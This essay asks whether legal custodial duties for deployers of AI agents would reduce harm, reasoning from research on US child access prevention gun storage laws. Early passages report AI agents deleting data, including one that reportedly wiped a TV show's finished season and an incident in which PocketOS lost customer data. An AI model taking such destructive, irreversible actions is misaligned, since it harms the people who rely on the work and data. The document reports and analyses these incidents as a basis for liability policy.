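# Would Custodial Duty Laws for AI Agent Deployers Reduce Harm? Evidence from Gun Storage Laws

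## What is a custodial duty, and how could it prevent harm?

A custodial duty is a legal duty to keep a dangerous thing or actor in one's charge under reasonable control, with a penalty for failing to. Zookeepers owe this duty to the public. Much of the United States imposes one on gun owners through child access prevention (CAP) laws, state laws that penalise adults when unsupervised minors reach, or could reach, their guns. Some form of CAP law has existed since 1981, so researchers have had time to study the results. A custodial duty law for AI agents would place a similar duty on the companies and people who deploy autonomous software. No legislature appears to have enacted an agent law modelled on gun storage, so any conclusion about agents drawn from the gun laws is an inference.

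In a typical gun case, from spring 2024, an 8-year-old boy in Warren, Michigan, climbed onto a chair, found his father's unsecured Glock on top of a kitchen cabinet and accidentally shot himself in the head. He survived. County prosecutors charged the father with several offences, including a breach of the state's new storage law. He pleaded guilty, and his sentence included probation and time served. *Holding Gun Owners Accountable*, a study by the gun-control advocacy group Everytown, describes the case. A newer Michigan case is still open. *Father of Detroit child shot by sibling charged* (Vicar, 2026) reported in October that a Detroit man faces charges. Prosecutors say his 8-year-old found an unsecured handgun and shot a sibling while three children were at home alone.

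In comparable software cases, the harm has been lost data rather than injury. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (October 2026) describes a production that gave an AI agent access to its server and left it unsupervised. The agent reportedly wiped the finished season, erasing months of work and leaving the show unable to air. In an earlier case, the software company PocketOS lost three months of customer data in nine seconds. Its founder, Jer Crane, blamed the tools, including the coding product Cursor and Anthropic's model Claude Opus. *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"; Baba Aissa, 2026) recounts that much of the internet blamed Crane. The loss seems to have been temporary, according to *Cruce de cables* (Wicho, 2026), written a week later about what appears to be the same incident.

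### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools towards a goal, with limited human direction at each step. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its permissions, such as the television production or PocketOS. The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the agent product. In Crane's case, the developers were Anthropic and the maker of Cursor. The argument over PocketOS was about whether the deployer or the developers should have prevented the loss, and a custodial duty puts at least part of that responsibility on the deployer. Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that neither party fully determines in advance what a modern AI system will do, so a deployer can be in charge of an agent without being able to predict its behaviour.

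A safeguard is a measure a deployer can take to limit an agent. Deployers can narrow an agent's permissions or run it in an isolated environment, where its mistakes affect only a copy. They can also require a person to approve risky steps, keep logs, hold backups and install a stop control. Either read-only access or a backup out of the agent's reach would probably have saved the television season.

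An AI agent is more like the child than the gun. In Warren there was a dangerous object, an unpredictable actor who got hold of it, and an adult who could have kept the two apart. In the server case the dangerous object was the power to delete everything, the unpredictable actor was the agent, and the deployer had given it that power. On this reading, locking the gun away corresponds to narrowing the agent's permissions. The parallel is an inference and does not hold in every respect, notably because developers shape how agents behave.

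Custodial duties also differ in how much fault they require. Negligence is causing foreseeable harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person would take. For example, a deployer never thinks to check whether its agent can delete the customer database, and the agent deletes it. Recklessness is knowingly taking a risk, as when a deployer sees the agent delete files in a trial but leaves its permissions unchanged. Strict liability is responsibility for harm regardless of the care taken. A tiger's owner, for example, is liable if it mauls someone, however secure the cage was. A deployer under strict liability would have to pay for the lost data even if it had followed every recommended precaution.

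### How child access prevention laws work

In 1981, Missouri became the first state to regulate how people stored guns at home, by making it illegal to recklessly give a person under 18 access to a firearm, according to *Child Access Prevention Laws and Juvenile Firearm-Related Homicides* (Anderson, Sabia and Tekin, 2018). Missouri's is a reckless-provision law, the weaker kind, which applies only when an adult knowingly or recklessly gave a child access. The stricter kind, the negligent-storage law, applies when an adult should have known that a child could reach the gun. The usual statutory phrase is "knows or reasonably should know", according to Giffords, a gun-control group that tracks state law. A father who says he never imagined his son would climb on a chair to reach a gun has a much stronger defense against a charge of recklessness than against one of negligence.

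The second difference between the laws is the trigger, the event that puts the adult in breach. There are three triggers, each later in the sequence of events than the last. The table gives the number of states using each, as Everytown's *Which states have secure storage, also known as child access prevention, laws?* classifies them, and a rough counterpart for AI agents. The last column is inference, since no such statute exists for agents.

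| Trigger | States | Example | Possible counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner leaves a gun unsecured, whoever is around | 6 | Oregon | The deployer runs an agent without the required safeguards |
| A child is likely to gain access | 7 | Minnesota | The deployer leaves damaging powers within the agent's reach and should expect trouble |
| A child does gain access | 13 | Texas | The agent uses a power it should not have had |

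Researchers sometimes combine fault and trigger in a single scale. *Preventable tragedies* (Cannon et al., 2023) uses a four-step scale in which reckless provision is the least strict step, followed by the three triggers, of which the always-locked rule is the strictest.

Early triggers let the state act before anyone is hurt, at least on paper, while late ones make criminal liability depend a good deal on luck. In Michigan, the duty begins before the penalty applies. An adult there must lock up a gun whenever he knows or should know that a minor is, or is likely to be, on the premises. But prosecutors can charge him only if a minor gets the gun and then carries or shows it in public, handles it carelessly or threateningly in front of someone, or fires it and hurts a person. If the boy in Warren had put the Glock back before anyone else came into the kitchen, his father would have broken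 the same rule but faced no storage charge. Connecticut similarly forbids unsecured storage outright, but makes it a crime only if someone obtains the gun and causes injury or death with it.

Illinois sets civil penalties that rise with the consequences. According to Giffords, an owner who should have foreseen access by a minor pays up to $500 for leaving a gun unlocked, up to $1,000 if the minor gets it, and up to $10,000 if the minor then injures or kills someone or uses the gun in a crime. Other states impose criminal penalties. In Minnesota, breaking the storage law can lead to a $3,000 fine and a year in jail. Some states also use a limited form of strict liability. In Hawaii, an owner who breaks the storage rule is strictly liable if an unauthorised person gets the gun and injures someone within two years. This liability doesn't apply to an owner who locked the gun properly.

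The laws also differ in which guns and which people they cover. Some apply only to loaded guns or only to handguns. Eighteen of the 26 states on Everytown's list protect everyone under 18, whereas Iowa and Wisconsin protect only children under 14, and eleven extend the rule to adults who may not legally have a gun. Most states excuse an owner if the gun was in a locked container or the person who got it had broken in. The locked-container exemption protects careful owners and also makes clear what to buy. Deployers would have to guess how to meet a duty to keep an AI agent under "reasonable control" unless the law or a regulator named safeguards that would count.

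### Why the number of states differs

Either 26 or 35 states have a child access prevention (CAP) law, depending on the definition. Everytown counts 26, leaving out states that punish only reckless provision. It therefore excludes Missouri, which pioneered these laws, and Georgia, which bans furnishing a pistol or revolver to a minor "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" but has no rule about locking guns away. *The effect of child access prevention laws on adolescent suicide* (MacAllister, Miller and Swanson, 2025) counts 35 states and the District of Columbia with some version of a CAP law on 1 January 2025.

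A July 2024 count by the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, found 27 states and Washington, DC with negligent-storage laws and nine more states with only reckless-provision laws, as reported in The Journalist's Resource's *Do child access prevention laws prevent gun violence?* The total of 36 states is one more than MacAllister and colleagues count, presumably because coders classify some borderline statutes differently. Sources also disagree about how to classify negligent-storage laws. Giffords lists Vermont among the states where a child's likely access to a gun is enough to violate the law and Maryland among those where the child must actually get the gun, while Everytown lists them the other way round.

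The date of a count matters too. Anderson and colleagues also counted 27 states in 2018, but they used the broad count, and only fourteen of those states punished negligent storage. Anyone comparing studies of these laws has to check which laws each study counted, because pooling them all averages strict rules with rules that seldom apply to ordinary carelessness.

### Five links between a law and less harm

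A gun storage law can prevent a shooting only by changing what people think and do at home. According to MacAllister and colleagues, these laws rest on the hope that legislation can induce owners to make guns inaccessible, and on research suggesting that locked guns are safer for children. The full chain from statute to prevented shooting has five steps.

1. People know about the law. Everytown's study of Michigan treats this as a precondition, since nobody is deterred by a penalty they have never heard of. For agents it would mean that the manager who connects an agent to the server knows the duty exists.
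2. They expect a penalty. Prosecutors have discretion over whom to charge, and an owner may reasonably doubt that anyone will charge a grieving parent. With an agent, somebody would first have to notice the harm and trace it to the deployer's settings.
3. They adopt safeguards they would otherwise have skipped. Owners who already had a safe do not count towards the law's effect, and neither do deployers who already kept tight permissions.
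4. The safeguards work. Colorado accepts a locked container only if the juvenile cannot get the key or combination, and Oregon has a similar rule, evidently because a safe is not much use when a teenager knows the code. An approval step that a tired employee clicks through has the same weakness.
5. The harm does not move elsewhere, which is to say there is no substitution. A teenager might turn to another means or another house's gun; a company might drop a regulated agent for a tool the law does not cover. Critics of storage laws worry about a different cost, that a locked gun is slow to reach during a break-in.

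The law's effect is the product of these links. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of deployers know about a duty, half of those expect a penalty, half of those add a safeguard, the safeguard stops half of the incidents it faces, and a tenth of the prevented harm happens elsewhere instead. The law then reduces harm by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, or a little under 6%, even though each step works at least half the time. This calculation assumes that all deployers are equally dangerous. If the careless ones are also the ones who never hear about new laws, which seems likely, the reduction would be smaller.

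Some of the links can be bypassed. Federal law requires licensed dealers to supply a storage or safety device with every handgun they sell, though buyers don't have to use it. Some of those devices presumably end up on guns whose owners don't know about state storage laws. Developers could similarly ship agents with narrow permissions on by default. It is unclear whether a duty on deployers would push developers to do this.

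There is another reason for some doubt about the second and third links. A father already has a stronger motive than any fine to keep a pistol from his son, and the television production had a strong reason to protect its own season. When the careless party bears the loss, a penalty can add little motive. At best, it makes people attend to the risk sooner. PocketOS is a better case for liability because part of the loss fell on customers who had no say over the agent's permissions. Herbosch similarly distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI system, such as the driver of an autonomous car, from people exposed to one without knowing it, such as a hospital patient. A custodial duty can help the second group most.

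A custodial duty for AI agents would add to existing law. Some AI statutes already bind deployers, and Herbosch argues that tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, needs only targeted refinements to handle AI agents. For gun storage laws, researchers can check each step between the law and its effect on harm. Surveys record what owners know and how they store their guns, court files record whom prosecutors charged, and death records cover the final outcome. No such law exists for AI agents, so its effect on harm can't be measured. Researchers can still examine how deployers behave now, and how they and their counterparts in other fields have responded to the duties they already have.

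## Did child access prevention laws reduce youth gun deaths?

Child access prevention laws probably reduced youth gun deaths, though by less than most published estimates suggest. Reviewers largely agree on the direction of the effect, but its size is harder to establish. States that passed these laws differ from other states in many ways that also affect youth gun deaths, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they can measure.

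### How researchers estimate a law's effect

Simply comparing states that have a law with states that don't gives a misleading answer. In 2020, New Jersey and Massachusetts had 1.8 firearm suicides per 100,000 people while Wyoming had 20.9, according to Purtle, Mauri and colleagues (2025) in *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*. Massachusetts has strict gun laws, but like most states with strict laws, it also has relatively few guns. A simple comparison would attribute the effects of having fewer guns to the laws. This is called confounding, where a third factor influences both the law and the outcome and makes the link between them look stronger than it is.

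Better studies follow states over time and compare the change in those that pass a law with the change in those that don't. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. Suppose, with invented numbers, that youth gun deaths fall from 10 to 8 per 100,000 in states that pass a law, and from 10 to 9 over the same years in states that don't. Without the law, the adopting states would presumably have reached 9 as well. The rate ratio, which is the death rate with the law divided by the rate without it, is then 8/9 or about 0.89, meaning 11% fewer deaths. This design assumes that death rates in both groups would have moved in parallel if no state had passed a law. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the rates moved in parallel beforehand, and they can adjust for other things that changed, such as unemployment, police budgets or other gun laws.

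The design still fails if an unmeasured change, such as a new suicide-prevention programme, occurs in the adopting states at about the same time. Youth gun deaths are also rare enough in most states that the yearly total varies a good deal by chance, so a study can easily miss a real effect. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval around each rate ratio, which is roughly the range of values that fit the data. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

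### What RAND's top rating means

The most thorough review of this research is *The Science of Gun Policy*. In January, RAND (2026) released its fifth and last scheduled edition, which assesses 18 types of gun policy and draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition. Purtle and colleagues note that, at least for effects on suicide, RAND considers only studies that compare outcomes before and after a law, so the crude comparison of Massachusetts with Wyoming would not qualify.

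RAND gives its highest rating, "supportive", to the evidence that child access prevention (CAP) laws reduce firearm suicides, unintentional shootings and firearm homicides among children and adolescents. Rosanna Smart, an economist who co-directed the project, told the magazine *Governing* when an earlier edition came out that the rating means "a relatively large number of studies with consistent and precise findings". According to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026), no other policy in the review has stronger or more consistent evidence behind it, and the evidence is strongest for laws against negligent storage. RAND announced the homicide rating in *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023).

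RAND gives a law a supportive rating when it is confident that the law reduces deaths, whatever the size of the reduction. MacAllister and colleagues point out that the studies behind RAND's July 2024 edition estimated rate ratios for youth firearm suicide and homicide from 0.24 to 0.90, or between 76% and 10% fewer deaths. A single policy is unlikely to have effects that varied, so some of these estimates are probably badly off. RAND was also less confident about suicide by any method, finding only moderate evidence in its 2023 review that CAP laws reduce total suicides among people aged 14 to 20.

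### Homicide

Cummings and colleagues published the first estimate in 1997. According to Anderson and colleagues, the study used death records from 1979 to 1994, with data from before and after adoption for twelve states, and found no evidence that the laws reduced gun homicides of children under 15. Death records may have been the wrong data to use, because they identify the victim but not the shooter. A storage law should mainly prevent shootings by minors, whose victims can be any age.

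Anderson and colleagues instead used the FBI's Supplementary Homicide Reports, which include the killer's age and weapon. They modelled the number of gun homicides by 12- to 17-year-olds in each state from 1985 to 2013, a period in which 26 states and the District of Columbia adopted CAP laws. With no adjustment for state characteristics, the laws were associated with 31% fewer of these homicides. The figure fell to 25% after adjusting for demographics, the economy, policing, politics and other gun laws, and to 19% after also allowing each state its own long-run trend. In the version published in 2021, it is 17%. The estimate shrank so much as they added controls that it might shrink further with controls they don't have.

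Other checks support the finding, though. Juvenile gun homicides showed no systematic trend in the years before a state adopted its law, so the later drop was probably not the continuation of an earlier decline. Homicides by adults with guns and by juveniles without guns did not change, although a general fall in crime should have reduced both. The effect came from states with negligent-storage laws and was stronger among white than Black juveniles. Reduced gun carrying is a plausible intermediate step. In earlier work, Anderson and Sabia found that 18.5% fewer high school students reported carrying a gun in the past month after states passed CAP laws, according to The Journalist's Resource. There were too few school shootings to show whether the laws affected them.

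Lott and Whitley, by contrast, reported in 2001 that homicides, rapes, robberies and burglaries rose after states passed CAP laws, as critics would expect if locking a gun makes it too slow to reach. That finding now carries little weight because their data did not separate gun homicides from others or identify young offenders, and because Pepper showed in 2005 that results in this line of work changed with the choice of model and that some could not be reproduced.

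Krista Haines of Duke University and her team analysed more than 17,000 child firearm deaths from 2009 to 2020, including over 10,200 homicides, and compared 36 types of state gun law. No law, including safe-access laws, had a detectable effect on child homicide, according to *Gun Laws Help Lower Suicides, not Murders, Among Children*. This may be partly because adults commit many of the killings of children, with guns they can legally unlock. Testing so many laws at once may also have hidden an effect. Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024) criticise models that test many individual laws side by side in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*. States often pass such laws together, and they argue that each law's share of the combined effect is too small for the data to isolate.

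Some studies of child victims do find an effect. Azad and colleagues (2020) studied 13,697 firearm deaths among children up to age 14 between 1991 and 2016. According to The Journalist's Resource, they found that CAP laws were associated with 15% fewer homicides, 12% fewer suicides and 13% fewer unintentional deaths. The similarity of these figures is slightly suspicious, because a lock should do far more to stop a toddler who finds a pistol than an adult who has the key. *A National Evaluation of the Impact of Child Access Prevention Laws* (Athey, Nestadt and colleagues, 2024), which covered ages 1 to 17 from 1990 to 2020, also found fewer firearm homicides where states regulated storage. Price and Khubchandani (2022) saw a similar pattern for Black children between 2015 and 2019, but it was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for state poverty and the density of gun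 dealers. Overall, there is better evidence that these laws reduce killings committed by minors than killings in which minors are the victims.

### Suicide

The commonly quoted figure for suicide, a 13% reduction (rate ratio 0.87), comes from *Adolescent Suicide, Household Firearm Ownership, and the Effects of Child Access Prevention* (Kivisto, Kivisto and colleagues, 2020). The study covered 37,652 suicides among 14- to 18-year-olds from 1991 to 2017, of which 19,402 involved a gun.

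The 13% reduction is for rules on locks and safe storage, so it is not quite the effect of a custodial duty. Kivisto and colleagues sorted eleven legal provisions into three categories: rules on locks and safe storage, criminal liability when a child gets or uses a gun, and criminal liability that depends on the child's age. Only the first category was associated with fewer firearm suicides, with a 13.1% reduction for each additional provision a state had (95% interval 2.7% to 22.3%). Within that category, the largest reduction, 34.6%, was associated with requiring all dealers, not just federally licensed ones, to supply a lock with every handgun. Of the provisions that make gun owners criminally liable, only one had a measurable association with adolescent firearm suicide.

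A figure often cited for child access prevention (CAP) laws mostly reflects rules about locks, several of which apply to the seller. Extending this result to AI agents is an inference, but if it carries over, it favours requiring developers to ship safeguards with their products over penalising deployers who fail to add them. It is also doubtful that lock-supply rules had so large an effect, because they affect only new sales, whereas a storage rule also reaches people who already own guns. The estimate implies that a third of adolescent gun suicides were prevented, which would be remarkable for a change in what some dealers include with a gun, and its interval runs from 5% to 55%.

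In the same data, suicides by methods other than guns also fell, by 8.7%. Kivisto and colleagues call this reduction unexplained and raise the possibility that unmeasured factors affected their estimates.

### Correcting the suicide estimate

A gun law should have little effect on suicide by other means, so any apparent change in those suicides is a sign of bias. Epidemiologists call such an outcome a negative control. MacAllister and colleagues used the 8.7% to correct the 13.1%.

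The method is short. Assume that some unmeasured factor, perhaps better mental health care in the adopting states, lowers every kind of suicide by the same proportion. The observed ratio for firearm suicide is then the law's true effect multiplied by this bias:

observed ratio = true ratio × bias

If the law has no effect on non-firearm suicide, the observed ratio of 0.913 for that outcome reflects only bias. Dividing the ratio for adolescent firearm suicide, 0.869, by 0.913 gives 0.952, which shrinks the estimated reduction from 13% to about 5%.

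MacAllister and colleagues then did the same with adult firearm suicide, reasoning that a law about children should hardly affect adults. Kivisto and colleagues had found a ratio of 0.944 for adults. Dividing 0.869 by 0.944 gives 0.921, a reduction of about 8%.

| Control outcome | Ratio for the control | Ratio for adolescent firearm suicide | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original estimate) | n/a | 0.869 | 0.777 to 0.973 |
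| Adolescent non-firearm suicide | 0.913 | 0.952 | 0.851 to 1.066 |
| Adult firearm suicide | 0.944 | 0.921 | 0.823 to 1.031 |

Both corrected intervals include 1, so the data no longer rule out the possibility that the laws had no effect. But the central estimates are still reductions, and most of each interval lies below 1. The reanalysis makes the estimated effect smaller and less certain, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero.

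The original finding is fragile. The upper end of its interval was 0.973, so any bias greater than about 3% is enough to push it past 1. The control ratios are also uncertain, so MacAllister and colleagues repeated the division for every value within each control's own interval. Most of the corrected intervals included 1 when the control was non-firearm suicide, and all of them did when it was adult firearm suicide.

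One objection to the correction is that suicide can be contagious. If a storage law prevents some gun suicides, it may also prevent imitations by other methods, and some of the 8.7% would be a real benefit of the law. MacAllister and colleagues reply that this indirect effect should be much smaller than the direct one, whereas in the data it is about two-thirds as large. They add that people who acquire guns have a higher risk of suicide by gun but not by other methods, which suggests that gun access affects almost only gun suicide.

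The correction also assumes that the hidden factor affects all suicides in the same proportion, which could cause an error in the opposite direction. Kivisto and colleagues found that where gun ownership was 10 percentage points higher, adolescent gun suicides were 39% higher but suicides by other methods were 37% lower. If the hidden factor were a fall in gun ownership that their proxy measure missed, it would reduce gun suicides and increase other suicides. The control outcome would then understate the bias, and dividing by 0.913 would correct too little.

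An effect of 5% to 8% is plausible on other grounds. In *Association of Increased Safe Household Firearm Storage With Firearm Suicide* (2019), Monuteaux, Azrael and Miller estimate that getting more parents to lock up every gun in the house could prevent 6% to 32% of youth firearm suicides and accidental gun deaths, depending on how many parents the intervention persuaded. A law that persuaded few parents would have an effect near the bottom of that range. Athey and colleagues found significant reductions in youth firearm suicide in data up to 2020, with no sign that young people had switched to other methods or that coroners had changed how they classified deaths. This answers the worry about substitution but doesn't rule out a hidden factor that was reducing all suicides at once.

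### Why would a law about children save adults?

The all-age estimates raise the same question about bias on a larger scale. Schell and colleagues analysed deaths in all 50 states up to 2019. They estimated the effects of ten gun policies together, adjusting for 28 state characteristics, including gun ownership, violent crime and political control. They used a model to predict each state's death rate from its own recent rates and its characteristics, then measured how far the rate departed from that prediction in the first five years after a law took effect. They chose the model after testing several on simulated data, where they knew the right answer.

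Five years after a state adopted a CAP law, the rate ratios for people of all ages were 0.94 for all firearm deaths (95% interval 0.89 to 1.00), 0.98 for firearm suicides (0.93 to 1.03) and 0.91 for firearm homicides (0.83 to 1.00). The Bayesian method also gives the probability that a law reduced deaths, given the data and the model's assumptions. This was 98% for all firearm deaths, 80% for suicides and 97% for homicides. *Changes in Firearm Mortality Following the Implementation of State Laws* (Schell, Cefalu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by much the same team, covered 1970 to 2016 and found a 97% probability that CAP laws reduced firearm deaths. The effect in that study was about the same size for suicide and homicide, according to RAND's *Firearm Use and Storage Restrictions Associated with Reduction in Firearm Deaths* (2020), whereas in the newer study it is almost entirely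 on homicide.

A 6% fall in all gun deaths is surprisingly large for a law about children. About 39,000 Americans die from gunshots each year, according to Schell and colleagues (2020). In 2015, 2,824 of those who died were aged 19 or younger, according to data cited by Anderson and colleagues. Young people therefore account for roughly 7% of gun deaths, so a CAP law that prevented 13% of their deaths would reduce the total by about 1%. To reach 6% through young victims alone, the law would have to prevent more than four-fifths of their deaths. Preventing minors from shooting adults would also lower the total, but that effect would have to be large to explain the rest of the 6%.

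The rest must come from spillover or confounding. Spillover could occur when an owner who buys a safe because of a toddler also puts the gun out of reach of a suicidal spouse, a visiting cousin or a burglar. Kivisto and colleagues cite a suggestion by Webster's team that CAP laws protect others in the household by raising awareness and shifting norms in favour of safer storage. Schell and colleagues found that the estimated effect grew over the five years, which is consistent with a gradual change in habits.

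MacAllister and colleagues think spillover can explain only a little, at least for suicide. Most adults who die by gun suicide are men, and men in homes with guns almost always own them, so they can open the safe themselves. The adults most likely to benefit are those who live with a gun they don't own. They are about a tenth of US adults, and most are women. By this reasoning, the 6% reduction in adult firearm suicide that Kivisto and colleagues found is too large to be mainly an effect of the laws, and the 2% that Schell and colleagues estimate for all ages is much more believable.

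The estimated 9% drop in gun homicides across all ages is then the result that needs explaining, because it conflicts with research on juvenile offenders. Anderson and colleagues found that CAP laws reduced gun homicides by minors by 17% to 19% and had no detectable effect on gun homicides by adults. If both findings are right, the laws could lower all gun homicides by 9% only if minors committed about half of them, and their actual share is far smaller. Either the laws also reduce killings by adults, perhaps because locked guns are harder to steal, or the all-age estimate reflects something besides the laws. If the laws do affect adult killers, the lack of change in adult homicides would no longer be good evidence that the laws caused the drop Anderson and colleagues found among minors. The two studies can't both be taken entirely at face value, though imprecise estimates in each could explain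 part of the gap.

Kivisto and colleagues answer these doubts by stressing that the reductions were consistently larger for adolescents than for adults, as expected if the laws work as intended. MacAllister and colleagues call the two effects nearly identical, which is odd given that they were 13% for adolescents and 6% for adults. But they are right that a real effect on adolescents need not come with such a large effect on adults. Schell and colleagues found no meaningful rise in non-firearm deaths to offset the drop in firearm deaths. They acknowledge that an omitted variable could bias their estimates in either direction, and that their probabilities don't account for errors in the data or the model. They put more weight on the combined effect of several laws. Moving from the most permissive set of policies to the most restrictive was associated with 20% fewer firearm deaths.

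Confounding seems the better explanation for most of the 6%. Some spillover is likely, since locking a gun keeps it from everyone without the key, but it is hard to believe that the spillover is several times larger than the law's direct effect on young people.

### Do stricter laws prevent more shootings?

For anyone designing a new duty, the differences between types of CAP law may be more useful than the average effect. *Preventable tragedies*, a study of unintentional shootings by children under 18, reports the largest differences. Cannon and colleagues used media reports to identify 2,448 of these shootings between 2015 and 2021, with 926 deaths and 1,603 injuries. They compared the rates in states with different storage laws to the rate in states with none.

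| What puts the adult in breach | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a gun unsecured | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| A child is likely to gain access | 0.59 | 0.45 to 0.78 |
| A child does gain access | 0.76 | 0.61 to 0.94 |
| Recklessly or intentionally giving a child access | 1.06 | 0.85 to 1.31 |

All four authors work for Everytown, which campaigns for the laws in the top rows. The larger problem is that the study mostly compares states with one another. Only six states strengthened their laws during the seven years, so most of the contrast is between states that had strict rules throughout and states that never did. Cannon and colleagues adjusted for gun ownership, income, unemployment, region, and homicide and suicide rates, but state that they cannot determine causality. State rates for these shootings are also noisy. Wyoming, which had the country's highest firearm suicide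 rate in 2020, had the same rate of unintentional shootings by children as California, at 1.1 per million children.

Most studies that follow states over time also link stricter laws to larger reductions in deaths, though they don't confirm the size of the gaps. Anderson and colleagues attributed the effect they found on homicides to states with negligent-storage laws. Azad and colleagues found the largest reductions under strict negligence laws, and estimated that adopting such laws everywhere could cut firearm deaths among children under 15 by up to 29%. Kappelman and Fording (2021) studied suicides among people under 24 in 41 states from 1981 to 2017. Strong laws were associated with 8% fewer firearm suicides and weak laws had no significant effect, according to The Journalist's Resource. By contrast, Kivisto and colleagues found little association between any form of criminal liability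 and suicide.

Reckless-provision laws have no demonstrated benefit, probably because they seldom cover ordinary carelessness. A custodial duty that applied only to reckless deployers of AI agents might fail for the same reason if most agent accidents also come from inattention, though this is an inference from gun accidents, which are a different kind of accident.

The 72% reduction in the top row is too large for the law alone to have caused. Cannon and colleagues cite a study in which households that locked up both guns and ammunition had an 85% lower risk of unintentional gun injuries to children than households that locked up neither. Even if all these shootings happened in homes that locked up neither, about 85% of such homes would have had to start locking up both because of the law to produce a 72% reduction.

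## Did gun owners know about the laws and lock up their guns?

Most gun owners in states with a child access prevention (CAP) law didn't know their state had one, and the laws probably changed storage habits by a few percentage points at most. Such a small change casts doubt on the larger estimates of lives saved.

### What owners knew

The most detailed figures on awareness come from the 2019 National Firearms Survey, an online survey of adults in homes with guns. Rowhani-Rahbar, Haviland and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge of State Gun Laws Among US Adults in Gun-Owning Households*, compared the answers of 2,950 gun owners with the laws in force where they lived. In states with a CAP law, 36.7% of owners knew about it, 48.1% were unsure and 15.3% wrongly thought there was none. Owners were more likely to know about the other three laws in the survey. For example, in states that required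 owners to report lost or stolen guns, 64.0% knew about the requirement.

Some of the 36.7% were probably guessing. In states without a CAP law, 18.1% of owners believed there was one. If a similar share of owners in states with a CAP law would have said yes regardless, the law raised belief in it by only about 19 percentage points. The same subtraction gives 15 to 19 points for each of the other three laws. Owners therefore seem to know little about any of their state's gun laws, not just the storage law, and to answer partly from a general impression of how strict such laws are.

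These figures cover all gun owners, fewer than a third of whom had a child at home, so parents may know more. Awareness was even lower among adults who lived with a gun but didn't own one. Only 21.5% of them knew of their state's CAP law, though a spouse who knows the rule could press the owner to follow it. There is little sign that awareness of gun laws has become common since. *Has this been tested?*, a survey of California adults in 2024, found that half of gun owners had never heard of the state's "red flag" law, which lets courts temporarily take guns from people who seem dangerous.

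Deployers of AI agents might be more likely than gun owners to know about and follow such laws, since many are companies with lawyers whose job includes noticing new duties. This is an inference, and it is weakest for small firms and individuals, who are more like gun owners in this respect.

### What the storage surveys found

Between 2015 and 2021, the share of American gun owners with children who kept every gun locked and unloaded rose from 29% to 44.1%, according to *Firearm Storage in US Households With Children* (Miller and Azrael, 2022). The share with at least one gun both loaded and unlocked fell from 21% to 15%, but the number of children living with such a gun stayed at about 4.6 million because more families had guns. That number has since risen to nearly 7 million, according to *New JAMA Study Reveals Nearly 7 Million Children...* (2026), a statement by Moms Demand Action, a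 campaign group allied with Everytown.

Researchers have mostly studied whether CAP laws contributed to safer storage by comparing gun owners in states with and without them. *Child Access Prevention Laws and Firearm Storage* (Miller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used the 2019 National Firearms Survey. *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage in the US* (Oliphant, Degli Esposti and colleagues, 2026) used a national sample from 2023. *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage practices among households with children* (Lu and Berg, 2026) used the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a telephone health survey that the states run with federal support.

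| Study | Owners | Unsafe storage | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | National sample, 2019 | At least one unlocked gun | No difference between states with and without negligent-storage laws, after adjustment |
| Oliphant and colleagues | 2,264 owners, national, 2023 | At least one gun loaded and unlocked | No difference for CAP laws in general after adjustment; less unsafe storage under the strictest laws |
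| Lu and Berg | 26,466 owners with children, 24 states, 2021 to 2024 | At least one gun loaded and unlocked | 7.0% in states with CAP laws, 11.8% in states without; larger reduction where other gun laws are weak |

Researchers at a conference in September 2026 presented a similar analysis of the federal survey, covering 22,979 households with children and guns in 2017 and from 2021 to 2024. Unsafe storage was 5.85% less common in states with CAP laws. This figure is presumably in percentage points, since that would put it close to Lu and Berg's gap of 4.8 points. The difference was not significant in the data for 2017 and 2021 alone. The analysis uses the same survey as Lu and Berg's and several of the same years, so it adds little independent support.

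The results conflict less than they appear to. Miller and colleagues counted any unlocked gun as unsafe, while the two 2026 studies counted only unlocked guns that were also loaded. A father who hears about the law might unload the pistol in his nightstand but not lock it up, which would improve the second measure but not the first. The 2019 survey was also too small to detect a modest effect on parents. About 31% of its 2,950 owners, or roughly 900 people, had children at home. If they were split evenly between states with and without a law, chance alone could produce a gap of six or seven percentage points in the share with an unlocked gun. For all owners together, chance could produce a gap of about four points. The survey is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but it could have missed a small one.

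The 4.8-point gap probably overstates the laws' effect, however, because it isn't adjusted for other differences between the two groups of states. Oliphant and colleagues also found a raw difference in favour of CAP laws, but it disappeared once they adjusted for other characteristics.

Their result for the strictest laws held after adjustment and fits the pattern for unintentional shootings in *Preventable tragedies*. But in both cases, the few states with the strictest laws may have had more careful gun owners even before passing them.

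Oliphant and colleagues found an association between the laws and safer storage only in the least socially vulnerable counties, which are roughly the least poor and disadvantaged. Owners there may find it easier to buy a safe and be more likely to hear about a change in the law. Lu and Berg found a stronger association in states with otherwise weak gun laws, perhaps because owners in strict states already lock up their guns for other reasons. Both explanations are guesses. The differences themselves may be due to chance, since researchers who divide a sample in several ways will find some by chance, and neither team has confirmed the other's finding.

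If the first pattern is real, a custodial duty may not reach careless people very well. A duty on AI deployers might also have the most effect on well-resourced companies that already take some care, though this is a loose inference from counties to firms.

### Why these surveys can't show cause

All these studies are cross-sectional, so they compare different people at one time instead of following the same people through a change. Their results may be confounded, since a state may have passed its law because its voters already favored locking up guns. Adjusting for income, education and gun ownership helps only if those factors account for the difference in attitude.

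A difference-in-differences study, like those of youth deaths, would be better, but it would need storage data from before each law, and Miller and colleagues note that no such panel exists. Death certificates go back decades, but when most of the early CAP laws passed, no one was regularly surveying gun owners in every state about storage.

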